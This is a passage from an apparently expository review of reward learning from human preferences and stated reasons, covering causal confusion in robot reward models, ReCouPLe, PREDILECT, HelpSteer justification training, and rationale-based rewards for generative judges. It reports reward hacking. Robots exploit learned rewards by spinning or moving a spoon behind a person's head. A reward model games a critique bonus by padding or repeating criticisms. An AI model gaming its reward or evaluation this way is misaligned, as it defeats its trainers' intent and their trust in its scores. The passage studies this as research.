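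In the maze, an agent had to avoid lava and reach food near the top. Most of the recorded paths that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the tree gave a large reward for being anywhere in the upper third. The agent learned to get there, but the reward gave it no incentive to go on to the food.

In the driving task, the car always started facing right, which made goals on the right easier to reach, so most successful paths went straight ahead. The tree penalized leaving a narrow corridor in front of the car and sometimes rewarded facing away from the goal. Agents trained on it sometimes drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind them.

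Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion, because the reward model treated something that accompanied good behaviour as part of what made it good. Every question in the tree used a variable with a plain meaning, such as position or distance, which let them find the fault by reading the tree but did not prevent it.

Causal confusion may not fully explain the failure. The same recorded paths, with the same correlations, led to good rewards when the program supplied the answers, so something about the human answers, such as noise or a different idea of the task, probably contributed.

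To reduce the problem, Bewley and Lecue recommend balancing the recorded paths better or asking for comparisons while the agent learns. They tried asking for comparisons during learning in the maze, with one person giving feedback. At first they stopped updating the reward too early, and the agent sometimes halted just short of the food. They then spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, so the person had time to respond to the agent's mistakes. The region of highest reward shrank until it lay within the food area, and the agent reliably reached the food.

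## Robot rewards trained on one-sentence reasons

The causal confusion in Bewley and Lecue's reward trees also occurs in neural networks. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied it with three simulated robots: one had to reach a target, one had to feed a person with a spoon, and one had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program used the true reward to compare recorded paths, and the reward models learned from 52,326 of these comparisons.

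| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new test pairs | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots optimized the learned rewards well. Each learned reward scored the bad behaviour it had produced higher than the good behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward.

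In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached from the front during training. Moving it from front to back therefore brought it closer to the mouth, and the reward model learned to reward that direction of movement instead of closeness. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

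The test pairs had the same correlations as the training pairs, so accuracy on them could not reveal the fault. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input, the spoon's position, was relevant. A person would have to explain how the position matters, not just list it as relevant. The scratching robot improved sharply when given an extra input recording whether it had just made a proper scratch, even though this could be worked out from the raw data. This supports giving reward models human concepts, although this concept was close to being the answer. Tien and colleagues suggested asking people which features are causal and using their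 answers in training.

### Turning a sentence into a direction

Minjune Hwang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Masked IRL*) developed ReCouPLe, a method that learns from preference pairs with a short reason attached, such as "cube is larger". Their experiments are the most direct test of whether reasons help a robot's reward model when a correlation reverses.

In ReCouPLe, a language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into a list ψ. A trainable network turns the robot's path into a list φ of the same length. The reward is the dot product φ · θ.

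The reason's list defines a direction. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along that direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = [(φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)] ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward then splits the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. Suppose the reason is (1, 0), the task is (1, 1), path A is (2, 1) and path B is (1, 3).

| Path | Total reward | Part along the reason | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
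| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a person prefers A to B. The total reward gives A only a 27 per cent chance of winning, but the part along the reason gives A a 73 per cent chance. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would push A's total above B's, and the network could get there by changing either the part along the reason or the remainder. If the remainder represented the colour of a cube, the network could fit the label by changing how much it rewards colour.

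ReCouPLe limits this with a three-term loss. The first term is a Bradley-Terry loss computed from only the part along the reason, so that this part has to account for the preference. The second is a consistency loss, which discourages the remainder from separating the two paths. The third penalizes the network if the part along the reason makes up too large a share of the reward, because otherwise the whole reward could collapse into that direction.

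The consistency loss has two versions. ReCouPLe-EC (EC for "equality constraint") penalizes the squared difference between the remainders, which is (1 − 3)² = 4 in the example. If training moved both remainders to 2, the totals would become 4 for A and 3 for B, and the model would rank the pair correctly.

ReCouPLe-IC, where IC stands for inequality constraint, only asks the part along the reason to favour the preferred path by more than the remainder does. If d∥ and d⊥ are the preferred path's leads in the two parts, the loss is

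−log σ(d∥ − d⊥) − log σ(d∥ + d⊥)

The second half is the ordinary loss on the total reward. As with the mushroom swaps, for any given d∥ the loss is lowest when d⊥ is zero, but the penalty for a nonzero d⊥ shrinks as d∥ grows. When d∥ is 5, moving d⊥ from 0 to 2 adds only about 0.04 to this loss, compared with 4 in the equality version, before either term is weighted. The inequality version therefore lets the reward depend more on things the reason doesn't mention, whether they are other legitimate considerations or spurious features.

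People only have to supply reasons during training, because the finished reward model scores a new path using just the path and the task description.

### Swapping the colours

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in the Push and Place tasks. The test reversed the colours. A program built 1,000 preference pairs per task, each matching a path that handled the larger cube with one that handled the smaller. Every pair came with the same reason, that the cube is larger.

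Hwang and colleagues compared ReCouPLe with ordinary Bradley-Terry training and with a simple reason loss modelled on Pragmatic Feature Preferences. Like ReCouPLe, the simple loss trains the model to score the preferred path higher along the reason's direction, but it does not split the reward or restrict the remainder. The table shows accuracy with the colours swapped, and every column except the first is an average over the tasks.

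| Training method | Pick, two tasks | Two tasks | Four tasks | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, each task separately | 54.0% | 68.5% | 80.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Labels only, tasks together | 60.0% | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Simple reason loss | 62.0% | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3% | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

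In the first three columns, the reward models received the size, colour and position of each cube as numbers. With two tasks, ReCouPLe-EC did far better than any other method, while the simple reason loss and ReCouPLe-IC did barely better than training on labels alone.

With four tasks, the advantage nearly disappeared. ReCouPLe-EC averaged only 1.4 points more than a model trained only on labels from all the tasks together, and on Pull it scored lower, at 86.0 per cent to 90.7. ReCouPLe-IC averaged less than the labels-only model. The wider range of tasks seems to have provided much of the benefit that reasons provided when there were only two.

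The last two columns show results for reward models that took camera images as input, which makes them more likely to use colour as a shortcut. On Pick with two tasks, the labels-only models scored 16.7 per cent, far below chance, so they were mostly choosing by colour. ReCouPLe-EC scored 70.7 per cent. With four tasks, both versions of ReCouPLe were nearly perfect and kept a clear lead, while the simple reason loss raised accuracy on Pick from 53.3 to 80.7 per cent.

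### What the reason contributed

Hwang and colleagues then removed parts of the loss. Without the consistency loss, ReCouPLe's average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87.2 to 72.6 per cent with two tasks, close to the result for labels alone. With four tasks it fell from 87.8 to 74.5 per cent, well below labels alone. The model therefore needed both training to explain the preference by the reason and a penalty for explaining it in other ways. *Masked IRL* reports a similar result, in which the gain came from the penalty on irrelevant inputs.

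The reason was the same for every pair, so it gave the model no information about any particular one. It also could not rule out colour within a single task, because the network could have represented "red" along the direction for "cube is larger" and still fitted every Pick pair. This shortcut becomes harder when the same direction must also fit the Place pairs, where the larger cube is blue, because a colour rule would have to change between the tasks while a size rule fits both. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier may have benefited in a similar way from species that shared a concept but appeared against different backgrounds.

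If so, an unrelated sentence might have provided some of the same benefit, as long as both tasks shared it. Roth and colleagues tested this kind of possibility for image classifiers by using random words, but the ReCouPLe experiments have no such control. They show that linking pairs from different tasks through a common reason can help, but provide less evidence that the reason's meaning matters.

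Hwang and colleagues also tested paraphrases, replacing the single sentence with 16 versions per task, such as "object is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". Some even mentioned the misleading colour, as in "red cube is larger". ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy on Pick rose from 82.0 to 86.7 per cent, while ReCouPLe-IC's fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.0 per cent. So the method doesn't depend on exact wording. The paraphrases may work because the language model encodes their common meaning, or just because they share words.

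Writing a reason for every pair would be a lot of work, so Hwang and colleagues also tried giving reasons for only 25 per cent of the pairs. ReCouPLe-EC still reached 78.3 per cent on Pick, compared with 60.0 per cent for labels alone on the same two tasks. This is encouraging, but the missing reasons would all have repeated the same sentence. Leaving out three-quarters could do more harm if each reason described something different.

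More labels did not close the gap. With 2,000 pairs per task, training on labels alone reached 69.3 per cent on Pick, the simple reason loss reached 76.0 and ReCouPLe-EC reached 91.3. With 200 pairs per task, ReCouPLe-EC scored 73.3 per cent, still higher than labels alone with 2,000. But size and colour were perfectly correlated across all these pairs. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether a few pairs that broke the correlation, or ties between cubes of equal size, would have worked as well as the reasons.

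### Different reasons and a new task

A second set of tasks had a more realistic variety of reasons. A simulated arm moved a puck to a goal, sometimes around or over a wall. The true reward was a weighted sum of components such as gripping the puck and lifting it. For each pair, a program picked one component at random, using essentially Basu and colleagues' formula to favour those that contributed most to the winner's lead. It then attached a matching sentence, such as "lifts puck cleanly".

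Hwang and colleagues first added a misleading background. In the basic pushing task, preferred paths had a blue background and rejected ones had a grey one. In the version with a wall, the colours were reversed. When they swapped the backgrounds, training on labels from both tasks scored 36.7 per cent on pushing and 22.7 per cent on pushing past the wall. ReCouPLe-EC scored 71.3 and 76.0 per cent, and ReCouPLe-IC scored 79.3 and 90.0 per cent.

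ReCouPLe-IC did best in this test, though it had done poorly with the cubes. Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality version when a few recurring reasons explain most preferences, and the inequality version when there are many reasons and other differences between paths also matter. Forcing the remainders to be equal treats the stated reason as complete, the mistake that led to the wrong weights in the accuracy and length example. A developer who doesn't know how complete people's reasons are may struggle to choose between the versions.

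They also tested whether reasons help with a new task. They trained the reward models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, with 2,000 pairs for each task. The new task was lifting the puck to a goal with no wall in the way.

| Training method | Pushing past a wall (familiar) | Lifting without a wall (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.3% | 54.7% |
| Simple reason loss | 90.0% | 55.3% |
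| ReCouPLe-EC | 84.3% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 82.3% | 62.7% |

A reason such as "lifts puck cleanly" applies with or without a wall, so a model that has learned to recognize clean lifting can use that skill in both tasks. ReCouPLe's gain fits this explanation. But each task had only 100 test pairs, so each score has a standard error of roughly 5 points. The best model still ranked about a third of the new pairs wrongly, and ReCouPLe lost some accuracy on one of the familiar tasks.

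Hwang and colleagues tested whether better rewards led to better robots by using the reward models to score recorded behaviour, then training robots on the scored data. Robots trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often when colours were swapped and in the new task, where their success rate was up to twice as high as with the other methods. One of the clearest improvements in the colour test was on Pull, even though neither version of ReCouPLe had been more accurate there than a reward model trained on labels alone.

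These robots learned from a fixed set of recordings, which gave them less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. The robots of Tien and colleagues could try out new behaviour and discover that spinning earned a high score. ReCouPLe has not yet been tested on a robot that can search freely for high scores, which would be the hardest test.

The experimenters wrote the reason in the cube tasks, and the program derived it from the true reward in the puck tasks. None of the reasons came from people making the comparisons. The reasons therefore described the right rule accurately and gave the reward models information that the labels did not contain. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. If people's reasons are unreliable, a method that forces the preference to fit them could do worse than one that ignores them.

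### Reasons that people typed

For *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) recruited people online and showed them pairs of videos in which a simulated robot moved among three humans to reach a star. Participants chose the video they preferred and could type an explanation.

GPT-4 then identified which of three features the explanation mentioned: distance to the goal, distance to humans, or speed. It also judged whether the person liked the robot's behaviour on that feature and whether the feature's value was high or low. If someone liked how far the robot stayed from people, a program found the part of the preferred video where that distance was greatest, and training raised the reward there. For complaints, training lowered the reward for the matching part. The explanations therefore let training target the moments that mattered, whereas an ordinary label applies to the whole video.

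Twenty people gave preferences with optional reasons, and another 20 gave only preferences. Each group supplied 400 answers. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained only on preferences. In an earlier simulated test, where a program supplied both preferences and reasons, the method learned faster than ordinary preference learning with half as many questions. The reasons could not replace the preferences, though. On one simulated task, a robot trained on both earned a reward of 2,378, while one trained on the reasons alone earned 635.

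Participants' explanations were less tidy than the generated ones. Participants who had a preference explained it only 61 per cent of the time. One liked a video for its "fast speed", while another praised a slower pace, and both explanations went into the same reward model. Judged against a human's reading of the explanations, GPT-4 identified the features correctly 86 per cent of the time and the participant's approval or disapproval 77 per cent of the time. About 12 per cent of the features it reported were not in the explanation.

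The robot improved despite these errors, which is evidence that imperfect reasons can still be useful. But some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4's instructions, which described the robot's goal. Holk and colleagues found that when GPT-4 misread an explanation, its answer usually still agreed with that goal. The experimenters had also chosen the three features and written the code to measure them. A control that highlighted sensible moments without using the explanations would show how much the participants' words added. Holk and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced causal confusion, but they did not test this by breaking or reversing a correlation.

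People can also give a reason in place of a preference label. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) showed a person one path at a time and asked how to improve it. If the person says "move farther from the stove", the method turns the sentence and the path into lists of numbers and adds them to represent an imagined, improved path. The reward model learns to score this imagined path higher than the original. It also learns to score the imagined path higher than those that other sentences would have produced, because the method assumes that people mention the most valuable improvement.

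In a study with a real robot, users rated this method 23.9 per cent higher than ordinary preference learning, and it was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. Those figures measure user satisfaction and teaching speed, so they don't show how well the learned reward would work under a distribution shift.

### Letting people choose what to judge

The more recent *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects a separate judgement on each thing people care about. In one task, a real robot had to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. Annotators often found it hard to give an overall preference, because one attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another might deliver it safely but touch it with the gripper. They therefore wrote their own criteria, such as hygiene or smoothness, and said which attempt was better on each.

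The reward model learned to score an attempt on any criterion named in words. The robot then learned from all its recorded attempts, with each attempt's scores included in the robot's instructions, so that at test time it could be asked for high scores on every criterion.

With separate judgements, the robot plated the toast in 70 per cent of 20 trials. With about the same number of overall preferences, it succeeded in 10 per cent, so the number of labels doesn't explain the difference. The separate judgements were also quicker to collect, because annotators could give several after watching one pair of videos. Across four real tasks, the average success rate was 75 per cent with separate judgements and 34 per cent with overall ones. In the three tasks other than plating toast, however, Torne and colleagues had set the criteria in advance.

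In one simulated test, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the original demonstrations showed fast placements only on the left. When it learned from separate judgements of speed and peg, the robot combined the speed from one set of demonstrations with the target from another. It took about 253 time steps, compared with about 392 when it learned from the same number of overall judgements.

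The reward model in this simulation did not use language. It had one output for speed and another for the peg, so the gain came from judging the two separately.

How the robot used the scores mattered too. In a task that involved arranging two objects, the robot's success rate fell from 84 to 18 per cent when Torne and colleagues averaged the scores from the same kind of reward model and trained the robot with a different method. Since they changed both at once, it's unclear how much of the drop came from averaging. But the reward model had learned from the same detailed judgements in both cases, so better feedback alone was not enough to make the robot perform well.

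## A reward model that did worse with written justifications

In the robot experiments, the reward model received reasons as directions, highlighted moments or separate scores. A language model can use a reason more directly, by learning to write it out before giving a verdict. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 2025 Nvidia paper by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, tested this. Their model did worse when it learned to write people's reasons than when it learned only which response people preferred.

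### What the annotators wrote

Most of the prompts were real requests to ChatGPT, each with two responses. Three to five annotators judged each pair. Each annotator chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained the choice in a text box. Wang and colleagues kept the three grades that were closest together, and dropped pairs where these still differed widely or averaged to a tie. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

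The instructions gave little guidance on how to write a justification. In one example, a list was supposed to be marked with lower-case letters, and the justification was that the losing response used capitals and got its facts about respiration wrong. Another example was much vaguer, saying only that one could prefer the first of two texts on renewable energy for its additional information. Annotators wrote four sentences on average, or about 100 words, and only about half of the justifications contained the word "because".

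### Writing the reason before the verdict

Wang and colleagues split each justification into an elaboration, which discusses the two responses, and a statement such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2". Their model, which started from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, read the prompt and both responses and learned to reproduce the elaboration followed by the statement. A program then read the verdict from the statement. The training loss was the usual one for imitating text:

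loss = −Σ log p(next word | prompt, both responses, earlier words)

The loss includes a term for every word of the justification. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained another version of the model to output only the number of the better response, so its loss came from the label alone. They also trained scalar reward models on the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

They tested all of these on RewardBench, which has four categories. Chat contains easy comparisons between ordinary responses, and Chat-Hard contains closer ones. Safety tests whether a model scores refusals of unsafe requests above responses that comply, and Reasoning tests whether it scores correct math and code above incorrect versions.

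| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Full justifications, up to three per pair | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Full justifications, one per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Statement without elaboration | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Bare label | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
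| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Best Bradley-Terry | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The model with full justifications scored 3.4 points below the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but the justifications account for only part of that gap. The bare-label model, which also read both responses together and chose between them but wrote no reasons, scored 1.5 points below Bradley-Terry and 1.9 points above the model with full justifications.

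Knowing how strongly annotators preferred the winner did help. When Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by the strength of that preference, on a scale from 1 to 3, the score rose from 91.5 to 92.7. This single number per pair therefore helped the scalar model more than 100 words of written justification helped the generative one. The best model also used separate helpfulness ratings and an adjustment to its final weights.

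Wang and colleagues report one score for each version. They also used RewardBench itself to choose among saved copies of each model, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### Did the reasons fail to carry over?

Training on up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the Chat-Hard score from 71.7 to 82.2. Wang and colleagues point out that Chat-Hard is closest to the annotators' task of separating good general responses from better ones. They suggest that such reasoning is harder to extend to safety, mathematics and code. The annotators had not judged any programming tasks, because the prompts came from *HelpSteer2*, an earlier dataset from which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had tried to filter out code that the annotators lacked the expertise to assess.

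The Reasoning scores partly support this. They fell from 87.2 to 84.9 when the model learned from more justifications, while training on the bare label gave 90.9. Even before this training, Llama scored 86.0, although that figure comes from a public leaderboard and may reflect a different prompt. Learning to write like the annotators may have made the model slightly worse at checking mathematics and code.

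But the model that learned only the statement scored 85.3 on Reasoning, almost as low as the model that learned full justifications. A statement names the winner at the start, and only about half of the statements contained "because". So most of the loss on Reasoning appeared without the elaborations, which held most of the reasons. The bare-label model, which had no reasons to misapply, was also 7 points behind ordinary Bradley-Terry in this category.

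The gain on Chat-Hard is weak evidence too. The category has 456 questions, so the difference between 82.2 with justifications and 80.0 with bare labels is just ten questions, which could easily be chance. The 6-point loss on Reasoning is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, so this way of training on reasons did generalize worse to mathematics and code, though the reasons themselves may still have been useful there.

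Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that relying on human explanations is less effective than letting a model learn for itself why one response is better. They caution that their dataset was small and general, and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked. A dataset with a different size, subject or set of instructions could lead to a different conclusion.

Their interpretation is plausible for a model of this size. Annotators had instructions to put following the user's request first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. A large chatbot model has already learned that these matter, so a justification mostly adds information about how they apply to one pair of responses. In the ReCouPLe cube experiments, by contrast, the reason specified whether size or colour mattered. Wang and colleagues did not build a misleading correlation into the training data and then break it,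 so their RewardBench results don't show whether justifications help in that situation.

### Imitating text and judging pairs

The justification model also differed from the others in its objective, which mostly trained it to predict words. Suppose a justification has 100 words and the model's loss averages 2 per word, for a total of 200. A model that can only guess the winner has a loss of 0.69 on that choice. Knowing the winner for certain would cut the total by at most 0.69, while lowering the loss on every word by 1 per cent would cut it by 2, so much of what the model learns may be how annotators write.

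During training, the model also predicts the verdict after reading a person's elaboration, which often reveals which response won, but at test time it uses its own elaboration. If that elaboration starts with a false claim about one response, the model may base its verdict on the mistake. Wang and colleagues didn't run controls that gave the verdict more weight in the loss or replaced the elaborations with uninformative text of the same length, so they can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning to write them.

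The pairwise format is a further disadvantage. A pairwise model has to learn to reverse its preference when the two responses are swapped, whereas a Bradley-Terry model does this automatically because it scores each response separately. When Wang and colleagues trained the justification model without reversed copies of the pairs, its score fell from 88.1 to 86.8. They suspect that judging pairs is harder in general, because the model must in effect score both responses and then compare them. But the format doesn't rule out a high score, since Skywork-Critic, a pairwise judge of the same size that also started from Llama 3.1, scored 93.3 with different training data.

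### Five ratings or one

The annotators had also rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A scalar model trained to predict all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, and one trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0.

The difference is small, but the five-rating model's lower score is more informative because the model had an advantage. Wang and colleagues chose the weights on its five outputs that scored best on RewardBench. One option was to use helpfulness alone, so the model's helpfulness output can't have scored above 92.4. Learning the other four ratings therefore didn't improve that output on this test.

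The earlier *HelpSteer2* paper argued that a model trained to predict verbosity separately could learn to tell length from quality. But verbosity correlated with helpfulness at only 0.06 in that dataset, so there was little length bias to remove. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94, so it added little new information. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that learning such ratings as a side task made a reward model more robust, but they measured robustness by optimizing against the reward model, which RewardBench does not do.

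### An old test

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same Nvidia group, calls the benchmark "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Top scores on the benchmark, introduced in *RewardBench* (2024), had passed 95 per cent, leaving little room for improvement. In some mathematics questions, the correct answer was in a box and the incorrect one came after an "Answer" heading, so a model could pick the right response from its formatting. For part of Chat-Hard, GPT-4 had decided which response was better. These flaws affect the two categories that matter most here, although nobody has measured how much they contributed to the gap between justifications and labels.

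High RewardBench scores also became a poor guide to usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when developers used them to train a chatbot. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on the old and new tests were less closely related for existing reward models than for newly trained ones, which may mean that developers had tuned the existing models to the old test. The best Bradley-Terry model from the justification study scored 94.1 on RewardBench but only 70.7 on the newer RM-Bench.

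### Later training on the same data

Justifications did better in a rerun with a smaller model. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,000 of the same pairs, one with the Bradley-Terry loss and one to write the human justifications before its verdict.

| Test | Bradley-Terry | Human justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the same data | 75.6 | 81.0 |
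| HelpSteer3-Preference pairs | 71.9 | 72.0 |
| RewardBench, overall | 78.1 | 80.8 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning only | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.3 | 67.8 |

Justifications helped most on pairs like those in training, but the advantage disappeared on RM-Bench and on the newer, more varied HelpSteer3-Preference pairs. The lead on RewardBench came mainly from Safety, where the score was 88.0 with justifications and 76.4 without them. Hong and colleagues listed safety as a criterion in their instructions to the generative models, which may explain part of that lead. In a second version, where the models also learned how strong each preference was from only 4,000 pairs, justifications helped on RM-Bench too, raising the score from 66.3 to 68.9.

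The loss on Reasoning appeared again, but much of it seems to come from relying on a single generated justification. When Hong and colleagues had the model write 16 justifications for each pair and took a majority vote, its Reasoning score rose from 76.3 to 79.3, close to the Bradley-Terry score. The model had learned the same reasons in both cases, so they can't account for the whole loss.

Hong and colleagues attribute their Bradley-Terry model's weak performance to the small amount of data. Justifications may therefore help a small model that learns poorly from a few thousand labels, even if they don't help a large one. However, the rerun didn't include a pairwise model trained on labels alone, which beat justifications in the original study, so it's unclear whether the gains came from the human justifications or from using a generative model.

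In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the Nvidia group later trained a generative reward model on the same dataset without having it imitate the justifications. The model wrote its own analysis, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching people's preferences and helpfulness ratings. It scored 81.7 on RM-Bench, compared with 77.3 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs.

The two models had different starting points, though, and the generative model's had already learned to reason at length. On the group's newer and larger dataset, a generative model with that starting point scored 82.7, but one that started from an ordinary Llama model scored 72.5, below a Bradley-Terry model's 78.5. Writing an analysis before the verdict helped only when the model could already reason well, and imitating 100-word justifications may not teach that skill. Other researchers have since included human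 reasons or the quality of a critique in the training signal, and both *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) and *Judging the Justification* (2026) report gains over training on the verdict alone.

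## Training reward models to give the reasons people gave

The Nvidia model that did worse with written justifications had learned to reproduce annotators' explanations word by word. In 2026, several teams instead let a generative reward model write its own critique of two responses and choose between them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing correctly and for making the points people had made. The model could put those points in its own words, so copying an annotator's style earned no extra reward.

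### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Outcome supervision, the usual way to train such a model, rewards only the verdict. But when a model compares two responses, a guess is right half the time. If the model finds the real difference between the responses in half of all pairs and guesses in the other half, it will be right 75 per cent of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be guesses. Outcome supervision rewards these correct guesses as much as the other correct verdicts, and it reinforces whatever critiques came with them.

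*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. A reward model can correctly choose the first response because of its bullet points. The label fits both a preference for sympathy and a preference for bullet points, just as it fit both accuracy and length in the earlier example. Here, though, the reward model has written down its reason, so a trainer can check it.

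This problem is much smaller in mathematics, because a model rarely reaches the right answer through invalid working. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang et al., Alibaba) confirmed this on 500 mathematics problems before turning to preference pairs. Its method is called RM-NLHF.

### Comparing critiques with people's reasons

Trainers need people's reasons to check a critique against. All the teams took them from HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia's newer dataset, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. It covers general conversation, science, programming and several languages. The annotators of Nvidia's earlier dataset did not judge programming tasks.

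Wang and colleagues had a language model pick out the core arguments in a person's critique and in the reward model's critique, meaning those strong enough to decide the comparison on their own. Precision is the share of the reward model's arguments that match one of the person's. Recall is the share of the person's arguments that the reward model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

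If a person gave two core arguments and the reward model gave three, one of which matched one of the person's, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. A critique counts as sound only if its F1 is above 0.5.

By this measure, 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with a flawed critique. The figure was 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a reward model trained with outcome supervision.

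The team tested the measure on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 92 per cent of the labels when it compared each critique's core arguments with a person's, but with only 73 per cent when it judged the critique directly. The human critiques therefore seem to contain information that even a strong judge missed, although 49 is a small sample.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a finer measure, called rationale consistency. GPT-5 split each human explanation into specific, checkable points, and the researchers kept the pairs with three to seven points. Each of 19 language models then gave a short list of reasons, and another language model matched these one-to-one with the human points. The best models recovered only about 40 per cent of the human points.

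In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, both chose the better of two responses. o3 cited the other response's failure to name the product and to stay within 100 characters, and its explanation covered three of the four reasons people gave. o3-mini cited the better response's emoji and clear labels, and covered none of the four.

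A model can score 40 per cent even if none of its reasons are wrong. A model that gives five reasons can't cover a list of seven points, and two people might not give the same reasons either. The 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Estimates of how often models are right for bad reasons also vary with the test. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' comments on each pair into one reference critique, then judge whether other critiques identified the reference's decisive points. On this test, only 12.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts on HelpSteer3 had bad reasons, less than half the other estimate. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6 per cent, perhaps partly because it wrote the references and judged the critiques.

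### Four ways to reward a critique

RM-NLHF, from January 2026, adds a bonus to the reward for a right verdict:

- Wrong verdict: 0
- Right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less: 1
- Right verdict, F1 above 0.5: 1 + λ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A good critique with a wrong verdict receives nothing, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

Reward models exploited early versions of this bonus. When Wang and colleagues scored critiques by recall alone, the model learned to list many criticisms so that some would match. When they switched to F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism. They then told the scoring model to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

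Only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, they trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two responses and the critique. A critique with the right verdict gets a reward of at least 1, so it gets 1.3 if MetaRM predicts 1.3, but 1 if MetaRM predicts 0.8. They kept updating MetaRM during training because a fixed version became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed.

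The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from February 2026, later became known as RC-GRPO, where RC stands for rationale consistency and GRPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm. It multiplies two scores:

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 or 0. For the rationale score, the reward model lists its reasons from most to least important. At each reason that matches a human point, the method calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It then divides the sum of these shares by the number of human points. Suppose a person made four points and the model's first and third reasons match. The score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the second and third had matched, it would be (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29, so the model scores higher by putting the important reasons first. Unmatched reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score, which could encourage long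 lists.

R-Align, also from February 2026, gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and a judge model finds that the critique identifies the decisive points in the reference rationale. Otherwise the reward is 0. People's comments shaped the references only for HelpSteer3. For the other training data, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references from the labels.

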